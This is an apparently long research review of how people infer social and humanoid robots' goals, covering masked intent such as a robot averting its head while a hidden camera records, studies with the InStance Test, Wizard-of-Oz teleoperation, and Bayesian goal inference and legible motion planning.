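# Deception and masked intent in social and humanoid robots: how users form beliefs about robot goals, and why it matters for safety

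## What a social robot is and where its goals come from

A social robot is a robot built to interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or other social signals. People who share a home or workplace with a social robot form beliefs about what it is trying to do, and they use those beliefs to decide what to say in front of it or how close to stand. Research on robot deception and masked intent covers cases in which the robot's own signals cause false beliefs. In masked intent, the false belief is about the robot's objective or whose interests it serves.

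Suppose a home robot turns its head to the wall while its owner undresses, but a camera in its chest keeps recording. The owner takes the turned head for courtesy and carries on. Danaher discusses a similar hypothetical case, with a concealed camera, in *Robot Betrayal*. He credits it to Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues (2017), a group of legal scholars and roboticists whose essay *Averting Robot Eyes* proposes "honest anthropomorphism" as a design principle for home robots.

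The owner's inference would have been sound if a human guest had turned away. *Eye Gaze in HRI* (Admoni and Scassellati, 2018), a review of research on human-robot interaction (HRI), defines gaze aversion as a shift of gaze away from its main direction. When a person does this, an onlooker can tell roughly what the person has stopped seeing, because people's visible eyes are also what they see with. A robot's head direction shows what its cameras can see only if an engineer designs it to. *Ask Before It Tells* (2026) describes a small bedside robot designed to work this way. When the user shows a palm, the head is meant to turn to the wall and the lens to retract behind a sort of eyelid, so that the user need not trust a software indicator. The designers have not yet tested whether people read the movement as intended.

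This report examines how people form beliefs about a robot's goals, whether designers or operators can mislead them about those goals, and how that would affect safety.

### Kinds of robot, and where they are in late 2026

There is no single definition of a robot. Kaminski (2015), in *Robots in the Home*, finds some consensus on machines that sense, think and then act on the physical world, which covers both robot vacuum cleaners and androids. The robot ethicist Kate Darling, quoted in an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, says a social robot must also have a physical body, be autonomous and communicate with people on a social level. Requiring autonomy would exclude many robots in laboratory experiments, which a person controls remotely without the people facing them being able to tell. These robots still count as social robots in this report, because a user's beliefs depend on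 what the user sees and hears.

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body plan, whether or not it has any social use. *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026), a trade guide from Modern Robotics & A.I., lists a torso, two arms, a head and often two legs, and explains that the robot has this shape because it must use the doors, stairs, shelves and tools that people use. Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, moves plastic boxes around warehouses. Paro, a furry robot seal for people with dementia, is social but not humanoid. A finding about how people respond to one of these robots may not hold for the other.

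Few humanoids have reached homes. The research firm Smart Analytics Global, cited by Modern Robotics & A.I., estimates that makers worldwide shipped 16,500 humanoids between July and September 2026, about four and a half times as many as a year earlier, and that about 97% came from Chinese companies. Most went to factories, research laboratories and education. NEO, a household humanoid from the US company 1X, costs $20,000 or $499 a month. At the end of November 2026, it could be pre-ordered in the United States, but no delivery to a customer had been confirmed. The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) suggests that the home may nonetheless be where such machines go first. They are not yet dependable there. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the company Figure tested its robots in 30 homes that were new to them. The robots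 had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and they finished the whole task in 56% of trials.

Home robots are mostly vacuum cleaners, which give few social signals to misread. Shops have used Pepper, a child-sized humanoid with a tablet on its chest, since the mid-2010s, and the Chinese car maker XPeng plans to start training its IRON humanoid in stores in early 2027. Kaminski noted in 2015 that robot seals were already used in Japanese eldercare. Pepper is also very common in research. *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (Ashok, Babel and colleagues, 2026) tabulates ten recent studies of robots that use a language model to talk. Four of them used Pepper, including one with 50 participants in a project on older people, and two used Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. Laboratory evidence about social robots therefore comes largely from machines that differ considerably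 from the humanoids now leaving Chinese factories.

### Whose goal it is

Danaher sees nothing suspect in ascribing a goal even to a very simple algorithm, since its steps lead to some output. He finds it harder to settle whose goal it is. There are at least five places to look, and the goals found there may differ.

One source of a robot's goals is the manufacturer's commercial interest. 1X earns money from selling or renting out NEO, and Müller (2026) reports in *1X NEO* that the company also gains real-world training data for developing the system further. Such interests show in decisions about which sensors to fit, what data to store and where to send it, even if they appear nowhere in the robot's program. Kaminski notes that household robots will often share what they record with third parties or keep it in the cloud.

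A robot's goals also come from the instructions of its deployer, the person or organisation that puts it to work. At home the deployer is usually the owner, though guests and children meet the robot too. In a care home, the management deploys the robot and the residents talk to it. A resident may think the robot is there to keep her company when the management has set it up to keep her from wandering.

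A human may also control the robot remotely, in whole or in part, which is called teleoperation. 1X offers this openly. According to The Robot Report, owners of its NEO robot can schedule a company teleoperator to guide it through a chore it cannot yet do on its own. The owner knows about the session, but a visitor who arrives partway through may not. During the session, the robot's movements serve the operator's goals, which presumably include finishing the chore and might include looking around the home.

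The fourth place is the controller, the software that turns sensor readings into movement or speech. "Objective" will mean what a robot's program or trained controller actually steers towards, even if people hoped for something else. The apparent goal is the one an observer would infer from the robot's behaviour, looks and role. It exists only in the observer's mind, but the manufacturer does much to shape it. 1X's product page presents NEO as approachable and comfortable to be around, in a soft knit suit and neutral tones, so a buyer will have some idea of what the robot is for before it moves.

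In the averted-head case, these goals differ. The robot's apparent goal is discretion, but the objective of the software that moves the head may be only to point it at the wall whenever someone undresses. The owner, as deployer, asked for a tidy bedroom, and the manufacturer would like the footage. This can happen without anyone planning a deception. One team of engineers may have added the head movement to make the robot pleasant to live with, while another left the chest camera running because the robot needs it to navigate. Whether the result still counts as deception, and how bad it is, depends on definitions that need their own argument.

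### What a controller optimises for

People use "optimising for" loosely when they talk about robots. Strictly, optimising means comparing options by a score and moving towards those that score higher. Only some controllers do this, and most of those do it only during training.

**Scripted control.** A programmer writes rules that link situations to actions. The bedside robot in *Ask Before It Tells* has a small set of states, each with prescribed head and eyelid movements. A raised palm puts it into its privacy state, and it turns its head away until a timer runs out, whether or not the person has finished dressing. An onlooker may see tact in the turned head, but at best that tact is the designer's. Strictly speaking, the script doesn't optimise for anything, because it has no score. Its purpose is the programmer's, and anyone who can read the rules can check what they do.

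**Reinforcement learning.** Here the designer writes a reward, a rule that gives a number to what happens, and lets the controller improve by trial and error, usually in simulation. For a walking robot the reward might combine forward speed with penalties for falling and for wasted energy. The controller is a policy, π, which maps sensor readings to actions. Training adjusts π to raise

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

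the expected sum of the rewards r at successive moments, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In training, then, "optimising for" has an exact meaning: the process pushes J upwards. Once training is over, the policy normally runs without calculating any reward. It does whatever earned reward in the simulator, and in an unfamiliar kitchen that may be neither what the reward measured nor what the designer wanted, a gap that matters a great deal for safety.

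**Language models.** Developers train a language model to predict the next fragment of a text and then, usually, to give answers that human raters prefer. In a social robot, the model generates the speech, and a prompt, a set of written instructions that the user does not normally see, sets the robot's persona and task. The prompt steers what the model learned in training without adding a score for success at the task. Ashok and colleagues found that 90% of the prompts in the studies they reviewed defined the robot's identity and 60% its task, but only 20% mentioned privacy. None described the robot's body or the limits of its sensors, and none disclosed to users that a language model was generating the speech. If the owner in the bedroom asked such a robot whether it was still watching, it would give a plausible answer, but that answer would not depend on the state of the chest camera unless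 an engineer had linked the two.

**Vision-language-action models** take in camera images and an instruction in words, and output motor commands. Developers train them on demonstrations, often recorded by people steering the robot's arms by teleoperation, and adjust the model until its commands come close to what the human did in the same situation. The training optimises for resemblance to the demonstrators. The demonstrators had a purpose when they folded a towel, but it is an open question how far the trained model represents a folded towel as a goal.

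The method also has a marked weakness with unfamiliar tasks. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that robots of this type, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, can do complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at others. There are signs of progress. A model from the startup Physical Intelligence nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task outside its training. A model trained with Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 56% of the company's home trials, against 9% for a model trained without it. 1X (2026) has announced a related approach for NEO, using a model that draws on internet video and then on robot data.

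In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) observe that developers train most robot foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such machines, for task performance and not for how people perceive the resulting behaviour. This matters for users' beliefs because the training does not favour movements that show a bystander what the robot is about to do.

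A single robot can combine several of these controllers, such as a language model for the voice, a reinforcement-learned policy for the legs and a script for the head. Sinha and colleagues warn of robots that describe a plausible plan and then act in ways that contradict it. When different software produces the words and the actions, a user who asks the robot what it is doing gets an answer only from the software that produces the words.

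### The Wizard of Oz method

In many experiments on social robots, a hidden person operates the robot in place of any of these controllers. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method, after the story in which the wizard turns out to be an ordinary man working machinery behind a screen. Typically, the participant sits with the robot and believes it is acting by itself, while an operator in another room watches through a camera and chooses the robot's remarks and gestures, usually from a menu the researchers prepared. Afterwards, the researchers question the participant about the robot and, in a properly run study, reveal the operator.

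The method lets researchers study reactions to abilities that no robot yet has. It also lets them repeat the same lie or mistake in front of every participant, which an autonomous robot might not manage. But because a human supplies the timing and understanding, participants may form a higher opinion of the robot than they would if its own software were in control. Operators also improvise and get tired, so careful studies give them fixed rules. The results show how people respond to a robot that appears to act in a certain way, but they don't establish whether any robot's own controller would act like that.

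Every participant who does not suspect the operator has a false belief about where the robot's goals come from, even if the experiment was meant to test something else. A visitor who meets NEO while someone is teleoperating it through a chore could have the same false belief, and no researcher would be there to correct it afterwards.

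## Treating a robot as if it had intentions

A visitor who finds NEO halfway through folding a towel can guess its next movement without knowing whether software or a teleoperator is moving its arms. She assumes that the robot wants the towel folded and predicts what it would do to achieve that. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this method the intentional stance. Psychologists have since tried to measure how readily people take this stance towards robots and what affects their tendency to do so.

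### Dennett's stances

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature, such as expecting a roof to collapse under snow. Someone taking the design stance predicts from what the object's makers built it to do. A driver expects her car to slow when she presses the brake, even if she knows nothing about hydraulics. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the object as a rational agent and predicts its behaviour from the beliefs and desires such an agent ought to have.

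*Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) presents Dennett's example of a computer that plays chess. Nobody could track enough of its electronics to predict a move from physics. Someone who knew the program exactly could in principle work out the move by following its instructions, but by 1971 Dennett thought the best chess computers were "too complex for even their own designers to view from the design stance". An opponent does better to work out the best move, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expect the computer to make it.

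On Dennett's account, an observer decides which beliefs and desires a thing ought to have by considering its place in the world and its purpose. A home robot's purpose is much less obvious than a chess computer's, so users have to infer it from the robot's appearance, its manner and what the manufacturer has told them. If these suggest the wrong purpose, users can predict the wrong behaviour even when their reasoning is sound.

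People also switch stances when the one they are using stops working. *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a smartphone owner. She takes the design stance when she hears a beep and concludes that a message has arrived, but she may switch to the intentional stance when the voice assistant misunderstands her, and ask it why it is so stupid.

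### Predicting as if, and believing

A person can predict what a robot or a phone will do by treating it as if it had desires, while believing that it has none or having no opinion on the matter. Thellman and colleagues illustrate this with a cartoon in which Donald Duck chases two chipmunks who are trying to steal his pancakes. Viewers follow the plot by understanding that Donald is angry and wants his pancakes back, without believing that he exists.

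Reports of this research often fail to distinguish between explaining a robot's behaviour in mental terms and believing that it has a mind. Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind* covered an experiment in which people became more inclined to explain a robot's behaviour in mental terms. The article described the intentional stance as a belief that the robot had thoughts of its own, but the experiment did not measure that belief.

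The intentional stance also differs from anthropomorphism and theory of mind. Anthropomorphism is broader, since it covers attributing any human characteristic to something non-human, such as seeing a face in a cloud. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person believes or wants, including false beliefs. Marchesi and colleagues point out that someone can explain a person's behaviour by her mental states and still pick the wrong ones. People can make the same mistake with a robot, and masked intent depends on that mistake.

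Taking the design stance, or explaining the robot's behavior by its design, does not protect a user either. Suppose the owner of the robot with the chest camera doesn't believe it has a mind, and thinks its engineers made it turn its head so that it would not record her. She is as wrong as an owner who thinks the robot is being tactful, because turning the head does not turn the camera in its chest.

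### The InStance Test

Marchesi and colleagues built a questionnaire, the InStance Test, to measure how far people explain a robot's behaviour in mental terms. It has 34 picture stories about iCub, a humanoid research robot with a childlike appearance. Each story has three photographs above a slider, and each end of the slider is labelled with a sentence explaining what iCub is doing. In one story, reproduced in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* (Schellen and Wykowska, 2019), iCub receives three coins and looks at them. One explanation is that iCub thinks it deserves more, and the other is that iCub is counting.

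The participant drags the slider from the middle towards whichever explanation seems more plausible. Its final position gives a score from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental), and the average over all 34 stories is the participant's InStance score. The mechanical explanation appears on the left in half of the stories and on the right in the other half, so a habit of dragging one way should cancel out.

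In the 2019 study, 106 Italian speakers aged 18 to 72 took the test online. Their mean score was 40.73, somewhat on the mechanical side. The paper doesn't report an overall standard deviation, but its test statistics imply one of about 14.6, so roughly two thirds of people would have scored between 26 and 55. Average scores varied about as much between stories as between people, and the story averages ranged from 10.07 for the most mechanical to 78.16 for the most mental.

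Of the 89 participants who knew nothing about robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 averaged above it. Their individual answers tended to lie towards the ends of the slider. Most participants gave a fairly definite mechanical answer to some stories and a fairly definite mental answer to others, so the mean of about 41 should not be read as indecision about iCub.

The researchers found that the mean was significantly higher than zero and concluded that people sometimes take the intentional stance towards a robot. That is an easy test to pass, because a single answer away from the mechanical end of the scale lifts a person's average above zero. The stories that averaged well over 50 are better evidence of this.

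The wording of the sentences is a weakness. Before the study, 14 people with philosophy degrees rated the sentences without the pictures, on a scale from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale, so the researchers rewrote 15 pairs. The mechanistic sentence "iCub is counting" could still be read as describing a mental act.

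The test also has no human score to compare with iCub's. The researchers tried a version with a human actor, but participants found it very strange, and people don't explain human movements by motor calibration. Researchers can use the test to compare how often different groups give mental explanations, but not to measure how close people come to treating iCub as they would treat a person.

Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, revised the questionnaire. They gave the stories to 353 French speakers, dropped two that participants had found confusing, and used factor analysis, which finds questions that people tend to answer alike, to cut the rest to 12. These fell into two groups of six, one showing iCub with people and the other showing it alone. The mean score was 50.78 (standard deviation 24.21) for the first group and 30.62 (standard deviation 21.53)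 for the second. A second sample of 135 people produced nearly the same gap. The 2019 analysis had found no such grouping, but the revised test suggests that scores are about 20 points higher when the robot is pictured with people.

Spatola and colleagues also asked participants how much agency they saw in iCub, with items such as "self-reliant". These ratings correlated with the two halves of the test at 0.39 and 0.41. When the second sample rated a different robot, NAO or Pepper, the correlations fell to 0.22 and 0.08, and only the larger was statistically significant. A person's score for iCub is therefore a poor guide to how they will see another robot. The researchers also acknowledge that they only assumed mental and mechanical explanations were opposites. Someone might well think that a robot reached for a cup both because it wanted the cup and because its program made it reach, but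 the slider doesn't let them express this.

### Robots and people compared

Two years before the InStance Test, Thellman and colleagues compared people's judgements of a robot and a human by asking a different question. They showed 90 university students in Sweden pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen. 47 students saw Ellis as a woman, and the other 43 saw Ellis as a humanoid robot. Both versions did the same eight things, including mopping the floor, burning a cake and lying about having cooked the dinner. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated how intentional each behaviour was and how plausible they found seven kinds of cause, such as a conscious goal or a disposition.

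The average rating for intentionality was 4.14 for the woman and 4.16 for the robot. The ratings of causes did not differ significantly in 46 of the 58 comparisons. But the students thought the robot had less control over its behaviour than the woman did (4.08 against 4.61), and the gap was especially large for lying.

Students rated the plausibility that a conscious goal caused a burnt cake at 1.4 when the woman had burnt it by accident and 2.3 when the robot had. For a broken glass, the ratings were 1.6 and 2.5. All of these ratings are low, and the researchers warn against relying on single questions, but the difference matters for safety because it suggests that people may be a little quicker to suspect a purpose behind a robot's accident than behind a person's.

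The captions probably contributed to the close match overall, since they used words such as "lies" and "is happy" for both versions of Ellis. A student who accepted the caption had already accepted a mental description of the robot. The study shows that when a robot is described in mental terms, people can apply everyday psychology to it much as they do to humans. It does not establish how often they would do so without such descriptions.

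### What shifts attribution

In an influential theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, three factors affect how much people anthropomorphise. Roselli, Marchesi and colleagues summarise them in *The role of prior exposure* as what a person knows about the thing, how much she wants to understand and predict it, and how much she wants social contact. People know more about humans than about anything else, so they use that knowledge when something unfamiliar has human features. The theory implies that lonely people will anthropomorphise more, and that people who learn how robots work will anthropomorphise them less.

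Personal traits have had modest effects so far, and not always in the expected direction. Spatola and colleagues argued that people who enjoy effortful thinking would score lower on attributing intentions to robots, because they would work out the more accurate, mechanical explanation. But these people scored slightly higher, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.26.

*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) reports that people expected more anthropomorphic explanations from robots that looked more human. A robot's behaviour can have a similar effect while its body stays the same. Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues (2024) repeated in Singapore an experiment that the Genoa laboratory had first run in Italy (*Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*). Participants answered half of the InStance Test, watched three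 short documentary clips while sitting about 1.3 metres from an iCub that watched with them, and then answered the other half.

For one group, iCub behaved like a companion. A hidden operator had it greet the participants, ask their names and invite them to watch video clips, and it used its cameras to find their faces and make eye contact. At the climax of each clip, it expressed sadness, awe or happiness through sounds recorded by an actor. For the other group, its cameras were off. It said it was calibrating its joints, repeated the same few movements, and beeped at the points where the companion version expressed emotion.

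| iCub's behaviour | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | Italy | 41.72 | 54.08 |
| Human-like | Singapore | 42.77 | 48.62 |
| Machine-like | Italy | 43.41 | 44.97 |
| Machine-like | Singapore | 43.89 | 43.01 |

Scores rose only after the human-like session, and the two countries did not differ significantly. This is some of the firmest evidence in the field because a second laboratory, on another continent, found the same pattern. The session combined the greeting, the eye contact, the actor's voice and the emotional reactions, so the result doesn't show which of them was responsible. None of these behaviours reflected an interest in films by iCub. A programmer had timed the reactions and an operator had triggered the greeting, so a few minutes of staging were enough to make participants favour mental explanations more.

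Navare, Kompatsiari and colleagues (2022) report in *Task sharing with the humanoid robot iCub* that sharing a task with the robot also made people more likely to take the intentional stance. The evidence on emotional speech is weaker. In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025), people who talked to a NAO robot that made empathetic remarks credited it with more intentions than a control group did (21.89 against 19.26). The researchers call this difference significant, but their test statistic, 1.16 with 32 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a probability of about 0.25 that chance alone would produce a gap this large.

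In *Effects of erring behavior in a human-robot joint musical task*, Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2021) had people play a melody with iCub, which was programmed to make errors in 60% of the repetitions. With half of the participants, it pressed a wrong key, as a human player might. With the others, it stopped playing and moved back and forth between two keys as if caught in a loop. The mechanical errors lowered InStance scores. Such breakdowns remind people that they are dealing with a machine, so a robot whose errors look human may appear to have intentions for longer.

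**Conflict between stances.** A humanoid's body might encourage people to explain its behaviour in mental terms, while their knowledge that it is a machine discourages this. In *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of this conflict in pupil size, which increases with mental effort. Participants watched iCub pretend to play solitaire on a laptop and occasionally glance at a second screen. In one session its head and eyes replayed movements recorded from a person, and in the other they repeated a single pattern. After each session, participants took half of the InStance Test while a camera measured their pupils.

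The 34 people analysed had nearly the same average score after the human-like session (43.44) as after the machine-like one (43.80). An effect of the robot's behaviour emerged only when the researchers reduced each answer to "mental" or "mechanical" and concentrated on the 21 participants with a clear leaning. The nine who leaned towards mechanical explanations had wider pupils when their answer matched the behaviour they had just seen, which the researchers attribute to the effort of fitting a new observation into a judgement. This is thin support for the idea of a conflict, because the nine also had wider pupils when behaviour, answer and leaning were all mechanical, and the twelve who leaned towards mental explanations showed no significant effect.

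Roselli and colleagues tested the prediction that people who learn about robots will attribute less intention to them. They gave Italian high-school students aged 18 or 19 a 45-minute lecture on how robots work and what they are for. The students then watched two videos of the film-watching experiment. In the first, iCub seemed to be enjoying a film with a human companion. The second showed the experimenter controlling iCub from another room, to make clear that the robot had no will of its own.

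After the lecture, the mean score rose from 34.47 to 41.67 among 56 students at an art school, and from 34.97 to 41.79 among 78 students at scientific and technical schools. Among the 37 students on purely technical courses, it rose from 39.77 to 53.86. Roselli and colleagues suggest that familiarity made the students like robots more, and so see them more as fellow agents. But the study had no comparison group that skipped the lecture, and the students answered different halves of the test before and after it, so part of the rise could come from differences between the stories in each half.

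The researchers also considered whether the students, having seen the operator, were now attributing intentions to the person controlling iCub. They looked for a larger rise in stories that showed iCub with people and found none. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because a student could imagine a hidden operator behind any of the pictures. The InStance Test has no separate answer for "someone is making it do this on purpose", which would be the correct answer for a teleoperated robot.

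### Evidence from language models

Two recent experiments used language models without a robot body, so their results apply to social robots only by analogy. But they isolate the effect of what people have heard about the system, which is hard to do with a robot.

Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, had Mandarin speakers read short written exchanges while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. In one exchange, somebody says that she ate fried chicken all day, and the reply is "You ate so healthily!" The reply expresses an intention if it is read as irony, but otherwise it may just be a mistake. The researchers told 30 participants that a human had written the replies and 29 that an AI companion had, although both groups read the same words.

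Participants classed the incongruous replies as irony less often when they thought an AI had produced them. Two brain responses were also weaker. One comes about 200 milliseconds after a word and reflects early processing of its meaning. The other begins at around 500 milliseconds, and researchers associate it with the effort of replacing the literal reading with the intended one. Rao and colleagues call this a partial intentional stance, because participants attributed some intention to the AI, but less than they did to a person.

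In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) assigned 470 American adults to watch a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. The three videos followed Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances, respectively. Participants then rated the extent to which language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Only the companion video raised the ratings, and it did so again in a follow-up with 604 people nine months later.

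In the follow-up, those who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves, even though the video had not lowered their ratings of the model's mental capacities. People's willingness to rely on a system can evidently change even when their stated view of its mind does not. Makers of home robots, including 1X, also send messages of this kind. An experiment could readily test whether such messages have the same effect on robot buyers.

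### A way of speaking, or a belief?

An obvious objection to much of this research is that it records how people talk. A driver who complains that her car doesn't want to start doesn't believe the car has desires. Participants in the InStance Test choose the better of two sentences, and they may choose the one that describes mental states because it makes a livelier story. Schellen and Wykowska, who work in the laboratory that developed the test, accept much of this. They note that the questionnaire measures considered judgements about pictures of a single robot, not reactions to a robot in the room. They consider direct questions worse, because people are poor at observing their own thinking, and they call for measures that do not depend on what participants say.

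People's answers about robots' minds depend on how researchers ask. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* contrasts its results with those of an earlier study that asked directly whether robots had mental capacities. In that study, people attributed such capacities only to robots above a certain degree of human likeness. When participants were asked only for explanations, they used mental terms even for the least human-looking robot. The paper suggests that people attribute minds to robots spontaneously but hold back when asked directly. A sceptic could conclude from the same data that people readily use mental terms without believing that robots have minds.

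Brain recordings give only limited help in telling whether people's InStance answers reflect beliefs about the robot or habits of speech. Marchesi and colleagues, in the pupil study, describe earlier work that related these answers to brain activity at rest. Activity in the beta band, a range of fairly fast rhythms, distinguished people who favoured mental explanations from those who favoured mechanical ones. The scores therefore reflect something about the person and not just a passing choice on the slider, but a habit of speech could be just as stable as a belief.

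Schellen and Wykowska also review imaging experiments in which brain regions involved in thinking about other minds were more active when participants believed that a human controlled a robotic avatar than when they believed its actions were preprogrammed. In economic games, people cooperated less readily with a partner they took for a machine. These effects clearly go beyond the way people talk about robots. But they depended on whether people believed a human was involved, so they can be explained without assuming that people take the intentional stance towards robots.

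Timing measures come closer to answering the objection, because participants can hardly produce a timing effect by preferring one sentence to another. When people press a key and a tone follows, they tend to judge the two events as closer together than they were. Psychologists use this compression as an indirect sign that a person feels responsible for the outcome. In *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues had participants do a task of this type alone and with iCub, and report when their own actions and the robot's occurred. Whether the feeling of control extended to iCub's actions depended on how human-like the robot was and how much intentionality people attributed to it. In 2024 the same laboratory reported that a sense of shared agency with iCub appeared only after the robot had interacted with people in a human-like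 way.

Results for gaze are mixed. In *Adopting the Intentional Stance Affects Social Attention*, Marchesi, Kompatsiari and colleagues report that adopting the intentional stance changes how people attend to a humanoid's social signals. By contrast, in *In natural interaction with embodied robots*, 25 people wearing eye trackers met iCub under two identities, Jimmy and Dylan. They gave the two similar InStance scores (40.4 and 37.9), and how soon a participant looked back at the robot's face was unrelated to which identity they rated as more mental.

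On balance, the objection succeeds against the claim that people believe robots have minds, because no InStance result establishes this. It is weaker against the more modest claim that people vary in how far they treat a robot as an agent, because the timing results vary with the questionnaire results. Nearly all of this work comes from one laboratory and one robot, and researchers have not yet shown the same link for the robots people are starting to buy.

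For a user's safety, how she treats a robot matters more than whether she believes it has a mind. An owner may insist that her robot is only a machine and still undress in front of it because its head is turned away. The InStance Test does not measure which intention a person attributes to a robot, so a participant who thinks that iCub wants to help and one who thinks that it wants to cheat at cards could both move the slider to 80.

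## Working out a robot's goal from what it does

A user who treats her robot as an agent still has to work out what it is trying to do, often only from where it moves and what it picks up. Psychologists and roboticists share a mathematical account of how an observer infers a goal from such actions. The account also explains why she can watch a robot for a long time and still be wrong about its goal.

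### Inverse planning

Goal inference works backwards from observed actions to the goal that best explains them, as when an observer sees someone fill a kettle and infers that she wants tea. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people do this by running their expectations about planning in reverse. The observer assumes that the agent will take a roughly efficient route to its goal, given any obstacles, and looks for the goal that would make the observed movements sensible. The assumption of efficiency, which they call the principle of rationality, comes from Dennett's account of the intentional stance.

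Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing any movement. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, how probable these movements would be if the agent had that goal. P(goal | actions) is the posterior, the probability of the goal after she takes the movements into account. To get it, she multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each goal she is considering, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the posteriors add up to 1.

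Suppose a robot's hand rests on a table with a glass to its left and a pill bottle to its right. The user has no idea which one the robot will pick up, so each has a prior of 0.5. The hand starts moving slightly to the right. This movement has a probability of 0.6 if the robot is reaching for the bottle and 0.2 if it is reaching for the glass. (These likelihoods need not add up to 1, because each is the probability of this movement among all those the robot might make toward one goal.) Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for the bottle and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the glass. These add up to 0.4, so the posterior for the bottle is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

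The prior can reverse this conclusion. If the user has just asked for water, she might start with a prior of 0.9 for the glass and 0.1 for the bottle. The products are then 0.18 and 0.06, so after the same movement the bottle has a probability of only 0.25. A robot's appearance and advertised purpose can also affect her prior before the robot moves.

Baker and colleagues calculated the likelihoods from a model of planning. Each step carries a penalty until the agent reaches its goal, and the agent usually takes the step with the lowest expected total penalty. A parameter, β, sets how reliably it does so. The higher the β an observer assumes, the more they learn from each step and the more strongly they count a detour as evidence against a goal.

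To test the model, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. When a solid wall stood in the way, they remained undecided between the two goals behind it until the dot had gone round the end, because the same route led to both. When the wall had a gap and the dot went round anyway, they rated the goal that the gap led to as less likely, so they were evidently considering the route the dot had not taken. The model closely reproduced these judgements, and the most accurate version allowed the agent to change its goal along the way.

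However, the researchers helped the participants a good deal by telling them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the marked goals. The owner of a home robot has to think of the possible goals herself.

### Predictable and legible motion

If observers reason in this way, engineers can plan a robot's movements to take those inferences into account. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that people tend to assume go together. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly, confidently and correctly.

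The mathematics appears in full in a later paper, Dragan and Srinivasa's *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (2014). They assume that the observer expects the robot to keep some cost, C, as low as possible. In their examples C is lowest for a smooth movement straight to the goal, so that movement is the most predictable one. For legibility they use Bayes' rule. Let S be the hand's starting position, Q its present position, and V_G(X) the lowest possible cost of getting from a position X to a goal G. Once the terms that are the same for every goal cancel out,

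P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) × P(G)

The difference V_G(S) − V_G(Q) is how much the movement so far has reduced the cost of reaching G. If the hand is now much nearer to the bottle but hardly any nearer to the glass, the bottle becomes more probable as the goal.

The legibility score is a weighted average, over the whole movement, of the probability that this observer gives to the true goal, G*:

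legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger at the start of the movement, when knowing the goal is most useful. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the movement's duration. The score lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the reach for the pill bottle takes four seconds. The score is a weighted average of the probability the observer gives the bottle after one, two and three seconds, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the hand moves straight to the bottle, those probabilities might be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, which gives a score of (1.5 + 1.2 + 0.9) / 6 = 0.60. If the hand first swings out to the right, away from the glass, they might be 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, which gives a score of about 0.81.

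The wide swing is more legible but less predictable, since someone who knew the robot was going for the bottle would expect it to reach straight there. The two properties conflict when the objects are close together, because the direct paths to them start out almost the same. When the objects are far apart, the direct path is also legible. Dragan and Srinivasa compare legible motion to the careful handwriting people use for a reader, which nobody expects to find in a diary.

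They tested the distinction online with 432 people, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and a correct answer scored higher the earlier they gave it. Scores averaged 6.75 for legible motion and 5.73 for predictable motion, where random guessing would have earned 2.5. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of motion accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores.

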